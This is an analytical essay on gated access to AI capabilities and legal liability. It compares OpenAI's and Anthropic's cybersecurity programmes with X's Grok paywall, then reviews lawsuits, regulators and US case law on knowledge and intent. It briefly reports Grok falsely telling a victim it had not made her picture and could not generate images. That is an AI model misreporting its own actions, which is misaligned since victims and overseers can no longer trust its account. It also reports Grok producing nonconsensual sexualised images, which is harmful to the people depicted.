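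OpenAI's help page allows Daybreak members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use (OpenAI's term for the work Daybreak permits). A consultant with a client's written permission appears to satisfy the first rule but break the second, and would be safer applying as a partner.

### Data retention as a condition

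A provider can't investigate misuse if it keeps no record of what users did. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes an arrangement in which users accept closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. This is uncomfortable for testers, whose requests may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet.

Anthropic has softened this condition. In April its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data. By October Anthropic was admitting such organisations if they had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, though only for internal work. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control. Anthropic has to rely more on exempt organisations' own controls and honesty.

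Approval for Daybreak doesn't exempt an organisation from OpenAI's data retention. The organisation must request an exemption separately for each part of the service it uses. Projects that use GPT‑6 Cyber without data retention generally need an additional system called Private Safety Processing.

### X's warning to users

In January 2026, Musk warned that making illegal content with Grok would be treated like uploading it. Gilmour (2026) reported in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* that X's safety account repeated the warning and added that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts, and works with governments and police when necessary.

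Punishing someone who asks for an abusive picture is reasonable, but comparing the request to an upload understates X's part. A person who uploads a picture already has it, whereas a Grok user typed a request, xAI's model made the picture, and Grok's own account published it on X. The companies could have refused the request before the picture existed.

The warning also covered only illegal content, and the law on sexualised edits differs between countries. X acknowledged this a week later, when it limited one of its blocks to places where such images are illegal. Unlike a Daybreak customer, a subscriber didn't have to state a purpose or confirm that the person in the photograph had agreed. X set users no specific duties before they edited an image, so it relied entirely on the threat of punishment afterwards.

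### The government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, with the US government. Officials may know things Anthropic can't find out, such as whether a firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic doesn't explain in its published rules who decides if it and the government disagree, so a rejected applicant can't tell which of them to persuade. The rules also don't cover whether the joint review affects who is responsible if an approved team damages a power grid.

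The government also now has a role before any customer gets access. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for testing powerful models. As the America First Policy Institute explains, officials can test a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to trusted partners. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of a shift that is quietly moving decisions about access out of open politics.

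Anthropic had worked with the US government in June on expanding Glasswing, Capital Brief reported, and officials had reportedly approved the release of Fable 5. The Commerce Department's order still took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that month, ten days after the executive order.

Fear of punishment could make developers more cautious than is good for security. Experts warned in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that companies might remove abilities that defenders already use. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that AI companies have an incentive to limit their liability, not to secure the nation. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) recommends that federal rules clarify what counts as reasonable care and who is liable for cyber harm from frontier AI.

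While those rules remain unclear, developers have a reason to wait for official approval before widening a tier, because approval would help them argue that they had been careful. This reasoning is based on incentives, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI opened its programme to thousands of individuals, and Anthropic describes joint review only for its top tier.

Some researchers want the government to take on more of the work. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* calls the company programmes important but limited, and proposes a federal strategy to get strong models to agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) asks developers to preserve access for allied countries' security agencies and incident responders even when general access stops. It also suggests protecting developers from liability when they disclose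 incidents. A Lawfare comparison of the two companies finds that neither has a concrete strategy for using access to improve defence at the organisations that need it most. A small water utility may accept a long list of duties without the staff to carry them out.

### Real duties and paper ones

Ashley St. Clair complained that the Grok paywall left enforcement to victims and the police, which is one version of the broader charge that tiers only shift blame. Handing a duty to users is fair when they are better placed to perform it. For example, a tester knows whether a client has signed a contract, while OpenAI doesn't. But only the provider can compare behaviour across accounts, change the filters or stop an answer, so it can't pass those jobs to customers by requiring an attestation.

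To tell whether duties are divided in practice or only in writing, it helps to ask whether the provider can see misuse, acts on what it sees, and loses anything when its vetting fails.

| Programme | Can it see misuse? | Does it act? | Does it bear a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Largely, but not whether a target consented | It can suspend members at once; results unclear | Less than it would without the indemnity |
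| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Largely, but less for members exempt from retention | It can narrow or withdraw access; results unclear | Unclear from its published rules |
| X's Grok paywall | Yes on the public account, poorly elsewhere | It suspended some users, and later blocked some edits for everyone | None built in; X earned subscription fees |

The security programmes do best on the first question. On the second, both companies can act, but neither company's help pages include the number of members removed for misuse. OpenAI has shown that it will remove members because of missing security keys and its own technical errors, which are much easier to detect than an unauthorised attack.

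The tiers' weakest point is who pays when vetting fails. OpenAI vets the customer, but if the vetting proves wrong, the customer pays as much as it can. OpenAI still risks its reputation and any losses an insolvent customer can't cover. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its strongest models in June, but the government imposed that loss, and the cause was a way past the filters rather than a customer who should have been refused access. OpenAI would have a stronger reason to vet carefully if it gave up its right to indemnity from the customer in cases where its own checks had missed an obvious warning.

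X had the least excuse for leaving responsibility to users. The abuse on Grok's account was public and often repetitive, so X could see it without asking anyone for a passport or card number. xAI couldn't reliably count the harmful images on the separate app and website, so warning users there meant little, because the company couldn't tell how often they ignored the warning.

The people most exposed to harm are not parties to any of these agreements. If an approved tester shuts down a hospital, OpenAI's indemnity reimburses OpenAI, but the hospital would have to bring its own claim. A woman whose photograph a Grok subscriber had altered would have to do the same.

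## How officials and plaintiffs read the Grok paywall

The people in Grok's pictures had no contract with X covering what strangers did to their photos, so they needed officials or courts to act. By the end of January 2026, the British government, 35 US attorneys general and a woman in South Carolina had criticised the paywall. Officials mostly called it an inadequate fix. The claim that the paywall shows what X and xAI knew and wanted comes mainly from plaintiffs and commentators. Even plaintiffs use it more as evidence of profit than of knowledge.

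### Downing Street's remark

Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, said that the change turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". It was right that Grok could still produce such images, since subscribers were getting them on 9 January. The claim that X now charged for them was only partly true, because Grok's own app and website still made images for free.

Downing Street's phrase suggests that X was content to sell the capability, but it is a political criticism rather than a legal finding. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom and the courts decide whether X broke the law.

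Other politicians criticised the images rather than the paywall. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened the South Carolina woman's lawsuit, quotes several of them. Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the trend disgraceful, and Senator Ted Cruz wanted the images taken down and guardrails added. Representative Maria Salazar said the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it illegal to make, share or keep up such images, but the Act covers only publishing and removing them, not making them.

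### The attorneys general's letter

On 23 January, the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) announced a letter to xAI from 35 attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states and territories. In the letter, quoted by the newspaper group CNHI, they wrote that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design". As evidence, they cited xAI's "spicy mode" for explicit pictures and its repeated use of such abilities as selling points. They concluded that the ability to create intimate images without consent "appeared to be a feature, not a bug". They based this claim about xAI's intent on how the company designed and advertised Grok, not on the paywall.

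According to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026), the attorneys general wanted xAI's new safeguards to reduce the making of these images throughout X and Grok, not just put it behind a paywall. They also asked xAI to delete existing images, suspend the users who had made them and report those users to the authorities, and let people stop Grok from editing their posts. In their letter, the attorneys general therefore treat the paywall as a weak remedy, and they don't argue that charging for the tool proves xAI knew of the danger.

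The law firm Kelley Drye, in *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (2026), reads the attorneys general's letter as stopping short of accusing xAI of designing the platform for malicious purposes. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "by design", unless the attorneys general meant that xAI deliberately built a permissive tool without necessarily wanting people to use it on strangers. On this reading, they mainly expect a company to take responsibility once it learns of the harm. They acknowledged that xAI had met with some of them and that its measures seemed to have reduced the number of images. Most of them had not announced a formal investigation, so the letter made demands but no legal findings.

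Some signatories used stronger language in their own statements. In the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), Dana Nessel objected to tools that "deliberately make it easier to sexually exploit others". Brian Schwalb, attorney general of the District of Columbia, said that X had "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of these images. Schwalb may have meant the subscription fees, but the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* doesn't mention the paywall or explain where the profit came from. It says that xAI purposely gave Grok the ability to make explicit material and then built Grok into X. Two other signatories, Virginia and Oregon, sued Musk's companies in November, and Virginia's attorney general again pointed to weak safeguards.

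### Doe v. xAI

The South Carolina woman sued xAI as "Jane Doe" in a federal court in California, also on 23 January. Her case is a proposed class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way. The proposed class is everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualised or revealing picture without their consent.

Doe says she posted a photo of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next morning she found Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove it, and she reported it several times a day until it came down on the third day. By then, more than 100 people had seen it and she had lost about five hours' pay. She also complained to Grok and got a reply that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't generate images.

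The complaint makes 11 claims, including negligence, defective design, defamation and using people's likenesses for profit. Several of them allege that xAI "knew or should have known" that Grok would produce such pictures, a phrase that covers both actual and constructive knowledge. The complaint bases this on evidence such as:

- a June 2023 news investigation that found many sexual deepfakes on X
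- a senior employee's post in July 2025 that xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team, days before it launched Grok Imagine
- a reporter's test in August 2025, in which Grok produced topless videos of Taylor Swift although the reporter hadn't asked for nudity
- xAI's published instructions to Grok, which set "no restrictions on adult sexual content" by default
- safeguards that competitors used and xAI allegedly lacked or ran badly, such as screening requests and checking finished pictures before posting them

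None of this depends on the paywall. Grok had made the picture of Doe by 3 January, five days before X started charging, so the paywall is at best indirect evidence of what xAI knew when it harmed her.

The complaint uses the paywall mainly to show profit. It says that xAI "monetized" the abuse by charging for something Grok used to do for free, and that the period from 24 December to 8 January worked as a "free trial", letting people get used to the feature before X sold it to them. When users asked Grok to put women in revealing clothing, it offered them a subscription and linked to the purchase page. The complaint adds that xAI had advertised spicy mode as a benefit of its $30 and $300 monthly plans, and that the ability to make deepfakes drives demand for subscriptions.

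The timing gives little support to the idea that those two weeks were planned as a free trial. People had been able to edit images for free through Grok's account since about April 2025, and X's late-December change mainly added a more prominent button. The paywall followed a week of public outrage, which explains its timing at least as well as a sales strategy does. But the complaint says only that the period "acted as" a trial, which could be true even if nobody planned it.

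The complaint also says that requests did not slow down after the paywall, and cites an estimate of 1,500 deepfakes an hour on 9 January. The researcher behind that estimate, Oh, had measured 6,700 an hour a few days earlier, so the figure is better evidence that the images became less frequent. The complaint acknowledges that free users of the Grok app could still make a limited number of images, so people could make abusive pictures without paying.

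Grok's offer of a subscription is weak evidence that xAI knew a particular request was abusive, because Grok gave the same reply whatever picture the user wanted. But sexualised images made up so much of the account's output that week that xAI could hardly have been surprised when people seeking them received the offer.

Profit matters to some of the claims even if it proves little about knowledge. Under the California statute on using someone's likeness commercially, each victim can recover at least $750, plus any profits from the use. Ten thousand extra subscribers would have paid X $80,000 a month, slightly less than the minimum owed to 107 people. If the claim succeeds, the damages will probably depend much more on the number of victims than on subscription revenue.

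The rulings so far have been about procedure and have not tested the claim that X monetised abuse. Law360's case listing, *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026), shows that xAI opposed the plaintiffs' anonymity in May. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported that on 30 July the court let them keep their pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. By then there were four plaintiffs, and xAI was also trying to halt the case and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the court refused both requests.

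### Baltimore's complaint

Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX on 24 March under the city's consumer protection law. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) links the paywall to knowledge more directly than Doe's does, through the order of events:

1. On 31 December, Musk shared Grok's picture of himself in a bikini and commented "Perfect". The city calls this a public endorsement of the feature.
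2. On 1 and 2 January, posts from Grok's account acknowledged lapses in its safeguards and pictures of "minors in minimal clothing", and promised improvements.
3. On 8 January, X limited the feature to subscribers but left them able to make the same images.

The city concludes that the companies were already "on notice" of the abuse when they imposed the paywall, and so put revenue and engagement ahead of safety. It uses the earlier events and the public outcry to show that the companies knew about the abuse, and the paywall to show how they responded. This argument is more convincing than treating the price itself as proof.

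The second step is less solid than it looks, because the admission came from Grok. The city attributes those posts to the companies, but Grok had wrongly told Doe that it couldn't generate images, so its posts are poor evidence of what the companies knew. The city could find better evidence in Canada, where X and xAI told the privacy commissioner that they had begun investigating on 28 December, 11 days before the paywall.

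Much of Baltimore's case would stand even if X had never charged anyone. The city says the companies deceived residents by promising rules that Grok broke. Since January 2025, xAI's usage policy had banned pornographic depictions of real people. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the US Senate in 2024 that the platform had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, including computer-generated images. The city argues that people relied on such assurances when they joined X or uploaded family photos.

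Baltimore alleges that with the paywall, X turned "a widely abused feature into a premium offering" and made subscriptions more valuable just as the scandal was drawing attention to the platform. It also alleges that the same tools stayed free on Grok's app and website, which supports the claim that X failed to stop the abuse but weakens the claim that people had to pay X to commit it. Baltimore also attributes about three million sexualised images to the 11 days after Musk's post, although the CCDH count it cites began two days before that post.

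### Suits over images of children

On 16 March, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action on behalf of minors, alleging that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from an image generator that people used to make sexual abuse images of real children. The alleged profits include money from licensing the technology to other companies' apps. xAI could have earned that money without a paywall on X, so this case depends less on the paywall than Doe's and Baltimore's do.

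A separate proposed class action goes further, alleging that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and then uses them to train the chatbot, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The allegation is unproven, but proof that xAI knew what those training images were would be far stronger evidence of knowledge than a subscription requirement.

xAI has tried to place the blame on users. In July it sued one of them over sexual abuse images of children made with Grok, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported. This fits X's warning in January that users would face consequences for illegal images, and the company's later reply to Virginia and Oregon, which blamed "bad actors". A person who uses Grok to abuse a child deserves the blame for it, but that doesn't answer the complaints about how xAI designed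 the tool or why it left subscribers with access.

### What regulators have to show

The laws behind the main official cases depend little on why X charged for the feature.

| Authority | Law | What it has to show | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | X failed to assess the risk of illegal content properly, or to take proportionate measures against it | Open, with no finding as of 14 October 2026 |
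| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X failed to assess or reduce serious risks; a fine also requires intent or negligence | Formal proceedings opened in January 2026 |
| California's attorney general | State law, which includes the Unfair Competition Law | Under that law, an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Formal investigation announced by early 2026 |

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The paywall had been in place for four days by then, so it evidently hadn't settled the regulator's concerns. Ofcom responded more favourably to X's block on intimate images, which also applied to subscribers. On 15 January it called the block "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

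Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the duties at issue but doesn't mention the paywall. X must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and must minimize how long such content stays up. Only the duty to take illegal content down swiftly depends on X knowing about it. X could argue that the paywall was a proportionate measure because it reduced the number of public images. Ofcom could answer that subscribers still had the tool and some were still making abusive images with it.

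If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke these duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it.

Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that in February Ofcom announced a test of X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, and ruled that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom's case therefore covers Grok on X but not the separate app, where people could avoid the paywall.

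On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to Grok. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from such material without making a finding. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom is now deciding whether X met its legal duties.

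When MPs asked Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, about the challenges facing the regulator, he wondered aloud what Grok had actually done and said, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). If Ofcom needed its formal powers to learn how the tool behaved, a change in the tool's price was unlikely to reveal what X's managers had been thinking.

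The European Commission is examining X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Very large platforms must assess serious risks before launching a feature likely to affect those risks, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties intentionally or negligently, so it wouldn't have to prove that X knew what would happen. A proper risk assessment done before the edit button launched in December would help X more than the paywall added in January.

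California didn't join the attorneys general's letter, but Kelley Drye noted that it had announced its own formal investigation. The state's attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law, and Doe is suing under it. Her lawyers say in the complaint that plaintiffs don't have to prove the company acted intentionally or negligently, only that the practice occurred. On that view, a case could succeed even if xAI had meant the paywall as a safeguard. The paywall could still help show that a practice was unfair, because the test, according to Doe's lawyers, weighs a company's reasons and motives against the harm to victims.

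### Bans that apply at every tier

A ban on the tool itself makes the paywall almost irrelevant, because it applies equally to free users and subscribers. Minnesota passed such a law in 2026, targeting "nudify" technology, which people use to undress someone in a photograph. The News International's *Musk's xAI loses court bid to block Minnesota’s strict Deepfake pornography ban* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind and says it penalises generating such images without consent. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act applies later, once an image is online. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, which might have shortened the three days that Doe's picture was online by about a day.

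xAI sued to stop Minnesota's law in the summer. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the judge questioned why the company had waited three months if the matter was so urgent. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, although the US Justice Department had supported xAI's side, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported. The ruling left the law standing but didn't decide whether xAI had broken it.

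In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick argues that Minnesota's law isn't narrowly tailored, though he dislikes both Musk and nudify apps. Tools are hard to regulate narrowly. An app sold only for undressing people is easy to identify, but Grok is a general image editor that people can also use for that purpose. A ban limited to sexualised edits of real people who haven't consented would have little effect on ordinary users. A broader ban could make companies remove harmless editing features for everyone, including users who subscribe or verify their identity.

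## When the law treats a gate as evidence of knowledge or intent

Where no ban covers a capability, a claim against the provider often depends on what the provider knew and intended. A gate can be evidence of both, and it may support the claim on knowledge but weaken it on intent. A provider that vets its users probably knew that its tool was dangerous, but it probably didn't want people to do harm with it.

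### Four states of mind

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that writes working exploits, and a subscriber uses it to break into a hospital. The hospital then emails the company to identify the account. The company's state of mind depends on what happens after the email arrives.

| State of mind | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge | The company is unaware of a fact that a reasonably careful company would have learned | Nobody opens the email |
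| Actual knowledge | The company is aware of the fact | A manager reads the email |
| Recklessness | The company consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The manager realises that the subscriber may well attack another hospital, but leaves the account open to keep the fee |
| Intent | The company wants the result | The manager hopes for more attacks and helps the subscriber pick a target |

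The difference between the first two comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Comm. v. Sulyma*, which held that people don't necessarily have actual knowledge of a disclosure they received but never read. The definitions of recklessness and intent follow the Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about a man who sent menacing Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The Court placed knowledge between recklessness and intent, and said a person acts knowingly when aware that a result is practically certain to follow.

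Different claims require different states of mind. Constructive knowledge can be enough for negligence, but other claims fail without proof of intent.

### General awareness of misuse

The company already knew that somebody might use its tool for a break-in when it learned from the hospital's email that a particular customer had done so. American courts have usually required something closer to knowledge of a particular customer's wrongdoing before holding a company responsible for helping.

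In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, alleging that they knowingly let ISIS use their platforms and earned advertising money from its posts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but the family hadn't alleged that ISIS planned the attack on the platforms or that the companies gave it encouragement or special treatment. The Court described the allegations as mostly "passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. It compared the platforms to phone companies, which don't normally aid and abet a drug deal even if their conference-call feature made it easier.

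The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Justice Sonia Sotomayor discussed that decision in a separate opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The manufacturers knew that some dealers were selling guns illegally. But they sold through distributors they didn't control, and Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the manufacturers could find out which dealers were responsible.

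A trust gate changes some of these facts, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose the members of their higher tiers and ask what they plan to do, while the platforms in *Taamneh* did little to screen what people uploaded. Admission to a tier is a kind of special treatment, but a company that screens people to keep attackers out isn't trying to help the attackers. Choosing members also doesn't by itself show that the provider knew of a particular attack.

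### Intent inferred from a business

Companies rarely confess their intent, so courts infer it from how a company designs, advertises and profits from its product. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, whose free programs let people copy files from one another's computers. The opinion cites a study, commissioned by the plaintiffs, which found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. People could also use the programs lawfully, for example to share Shakespeare, and Grokster and StreamCast couldn't see which files their users were copying.

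The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product in order to promote infringement. According to the official summary on the legal site FindLaw, this applies even if the product also has lawful uses. There was strong evidence that both companies, Grokster and StreamCast, had promoted infringement. Both had pursued the users of Napster, a music-sharing service then under attack in the courts. StreamCast was planning to use Napster's expected paywall to attract people who wanted free music. One advertisement it considered warned that Napster would soon charge a fee, and asked, "What will you do to get around it?"

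Besides the promotion, the Court counted two other facts against the companies. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the programs more, mostly to infringe. The Court said that neither fact alone would justify inferring an unlawful purpose. It sent the case back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the companies were liable.

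Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had done nothing so obvious. Over roughly two years it received 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to music piracy, and a jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the piracy. Seven joined an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, under which a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can show this in only two ways:

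- the provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it
- the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use

Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough for secondary copyright liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) states the holding the same way. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) says the majority seemingly rejected an older test that required only knowledge and a material contribution.

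Cox's precautions were weak. It sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Sony also cited employees who had seemed more concerned with protecting revenue than with acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. The U.S. Supreme Court treated these measures as evidence that Cox had discouraged piracy. This is encouraging for AI providers, because a weak precaution helped show that the company lacked intent.

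Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's test too narrow. Under traditional tort law, a court can infer intent when someone knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Her example was a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, and a whole household or coffee shop might share that connection.

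Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, wrote that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". The criticism is most persuasive when a company knows exactly who will do the harm. Sotomayor pointed out that under the majority's test, an internet provider could sell a connection without risking liability to someone who says a rival cut them off because of years of piracy.

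### How far the cases apply to AI

Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that *Cox* may affect generative AI services. The ruling applies most directly when someone uses a chatbot to infringe copyright. Claims for negligence, defective design or unfair business practices have their own tests, and many don't require intent. *Taamneh* interpreted an antiterrorism statute but drew on the general law of aiding and abetting, so its reasoning may carry over more easily to a claim that an AI company helped a criminal.

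AI providers also have much more control than the companies in these cases. Cox supplied a connection and couldn't directly control how people used it, while Grokster's program ran on its users' computers. An AI provider receives each request and can refuse it, and its model produces the answer. When Grok alters a photograph and posts the result, the person in the picture can argue that xAI's own product caused the harm. A court might then not need to decide when a company is responsible for someone else's wrong. The hospital break-in is closer to the older cases, because the AI tool wrote the exploit but the subscriber carried out the attack.

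If a court borrowed the tailoring test from *Cox*, makers of dual-use tools would have a good defence. OpenAI trained its Cyber models to accept most sensitive security requests, but penetration testers have lawful uses for the answers. The maker of an app that only undresses strangers in photographs would have a much weaker defence.

Sotomayor's reasoning would be less favourable to a provider that checks identities. Cox didn't know who was using a connection. A provider that links an account to one person's passport and logs requests may know who the user is and what they are doing. If its monitoring then flags an attack, a plaintiff has much better evidence that the provider knew about that particular misuse.

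### Safety measures that follow an injury

Suppose the company starts vetting its subscribers a week after the hospital break-in. The hospital might say that this proves the company should have vetted them all along. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* prevents that argument. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a plaintiff can't use it to prove:

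- negligence
- other culpable conduct
- a defect in a product or its design
- the need for a warning or instruction

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. First, a safety improvement isn't really an admission of fault, because people also make improvements after accidents that were nobody's fault. The committee quoted a Victorian judge who refused to conclude that the world was foolish before just because it "gets wiser as it gets older". The second reason, which the committee found more persuasive, was that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. The committee listed changes in company rules among the measures that courts had excluded as evidence, so a new access rule could qualify, as a repair does.

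A court may still admit the evidence for another purpose. A plaintiff can use it to challenge a witness's credibility, or to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution if the defendant disputes them. In one case the committee cited, an aircraft manufacturer's later redesign helped to show that a safer part was feasible. In another, a contractor's later warning signs showed that it controlled the stretch of road. If the AI company told a jury that vetting subscribers was impossible, the hospital could reply that the company began vetting them a week later. The company could keep that evidence out by conceding that vetting was feasible. Even when an exception applies, the judge can exclude the evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

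The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it would not keep out evidence of the vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic did before a customer's attack, though both companies would probably want a jury to hear about it. A second hospital, attacked after the vetting began, could also use the new policy as evidence that the company understood the danger by then.

### Whether the Grok paywall qualifies

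For people whom Grok depicted before X introduced the paywall on 8 January, the rule applies if the paywall would have made their injury less likely. The wording concerns the measure's effect, so X might not have to prove that it meant to protect anyone. Before the paywall, verified users made 22% of the images from Grok's public account. If abusive requests followed the same pattern, most came from people who then lost access to that account. But if a paying subscriber requested the picture, the victim could argue that the paywall would have made no difference.

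X would have to defend the paywall as a real protection to keep it out of evidence. Plaintiffs could avoid the rule more easily by calling the paywall a sales tactic, but a sales tactic is weaker evidence that X recognised the danger. They might not need the paywall to show that, since a court could instead admit it as evidence of profit when calculating damages.

People whom Grok depicted after 8 January have a simpler argument. The paywall came before their injury, so Rule 407 would not stop them from using it to argue, as Baltimore does, that X already knew of the abuse when it let subscribers keep the tool. If xAI disputed that it could have blocked such edits earlier, plaintiffs might also use the content block that X announced on 14 January to show that it could have.

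Rule 407 doesn't affect other evidence of what a company knew before an injury, such as complaints it had already received. It also doesn't stop plaintiffs from describing a paywall in a legal complaint, or journalists and foreign regulators from drawing their own conclusions.

### Where companies have to look for risks

Companies covered by the UK's Online Safety Act or the EU's Digital Services Act must record risks to comply. The British Act requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content, and to reassess it before significantly changing their design. The EU Act requires very large platforms to assess serious risks every year and before a risky launch. Under both laws, companies must then act to reduce the risks they find.

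Suppose that before a social network launches a photo editor, an employee writes a memo warning that people will use it to undress strangers. In an American negligence case, a plaintiff would quote the memo to prove that the company foresaw the harm. In a British or European investigation, failing to assess that risk could itself be a breach.

The memo would not protect a company that ignored it. A regulator can compare the danger described in the memo with the measure the company chose. If that measure was a paywall, the company would have to explain why subscribers could still do the dangerous things it describes. Negligence is enough for an EU fine, so a company that recorded a serious risk and did nothing would struggle to defend itself.

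These duties fall mainly on online platforms and search services, so they may not cover a company that only supplies a security tool.

### Four gates and the same attack

Suppose four companies sell the same exploit-writing tool, and a customer of each uses it to shut down a hospital. The companies differ only in how they control and advertise access.

| Gate | Evidence that the company knew of the danger before the attack | Evidence that it wanted misuse | Effect of Rule 407 |
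|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting before release | Strong | Points the other way | None |
| Vetting added after the attack | Weak | Points the other way, but bad publicity may have forced the change | Excludes the vetting as proof of fault for this attack |
| A price alone, from launch | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| A price, with advertisements offering access to other people's networks | Strong | Strong | None |

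The first and last companies both knew that the tool was dangerous, but a court should draw opposite conclusions about what they wanted. To see why, suppose that 500 of 1,000 companies know their tools are dangerous, and 300 of those 500 vet their users. Of the 500 that don't know, only 25 vet. A company that vets therefore has a 92% chance of knowing its tool is dangerous (300 ÷ 325), compared with 50% for the whole group.

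Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 companies want people to misuse their tools, and that ten of those 100 vet users to look respectable. Then ten of the 325 companies that vet want misuse, or 3%, compared with 10% of all the companies. So vetting is evidence of knowledge but also evidence against intent. If 80% of companies charge for access, regardless of what they know or want, charging changes neither estimate. But if 30 of the 100 companies that want misuse advertise their tools for it, and only one of the other 900 does, 97% of the companies that advertise this way want misuse (30 ÷ 31).

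The advertisement is therefore much stronger evidence than the price. Grokster and StreamCast charged their users nothing, and the Court still found substantial evidence of an unlawful purpose.

Timing matters most for the price-only company. If it had introduced the charge a week after an earlier attack, a later victim could argue that the company knew about that attack and was responding to it. The charge still wouldn't show that the company wanted another attack. It might have been a clumsy attempt to discourage casual users or a way to profit from publicity. Internal messages would be better evidence of the company's motive.

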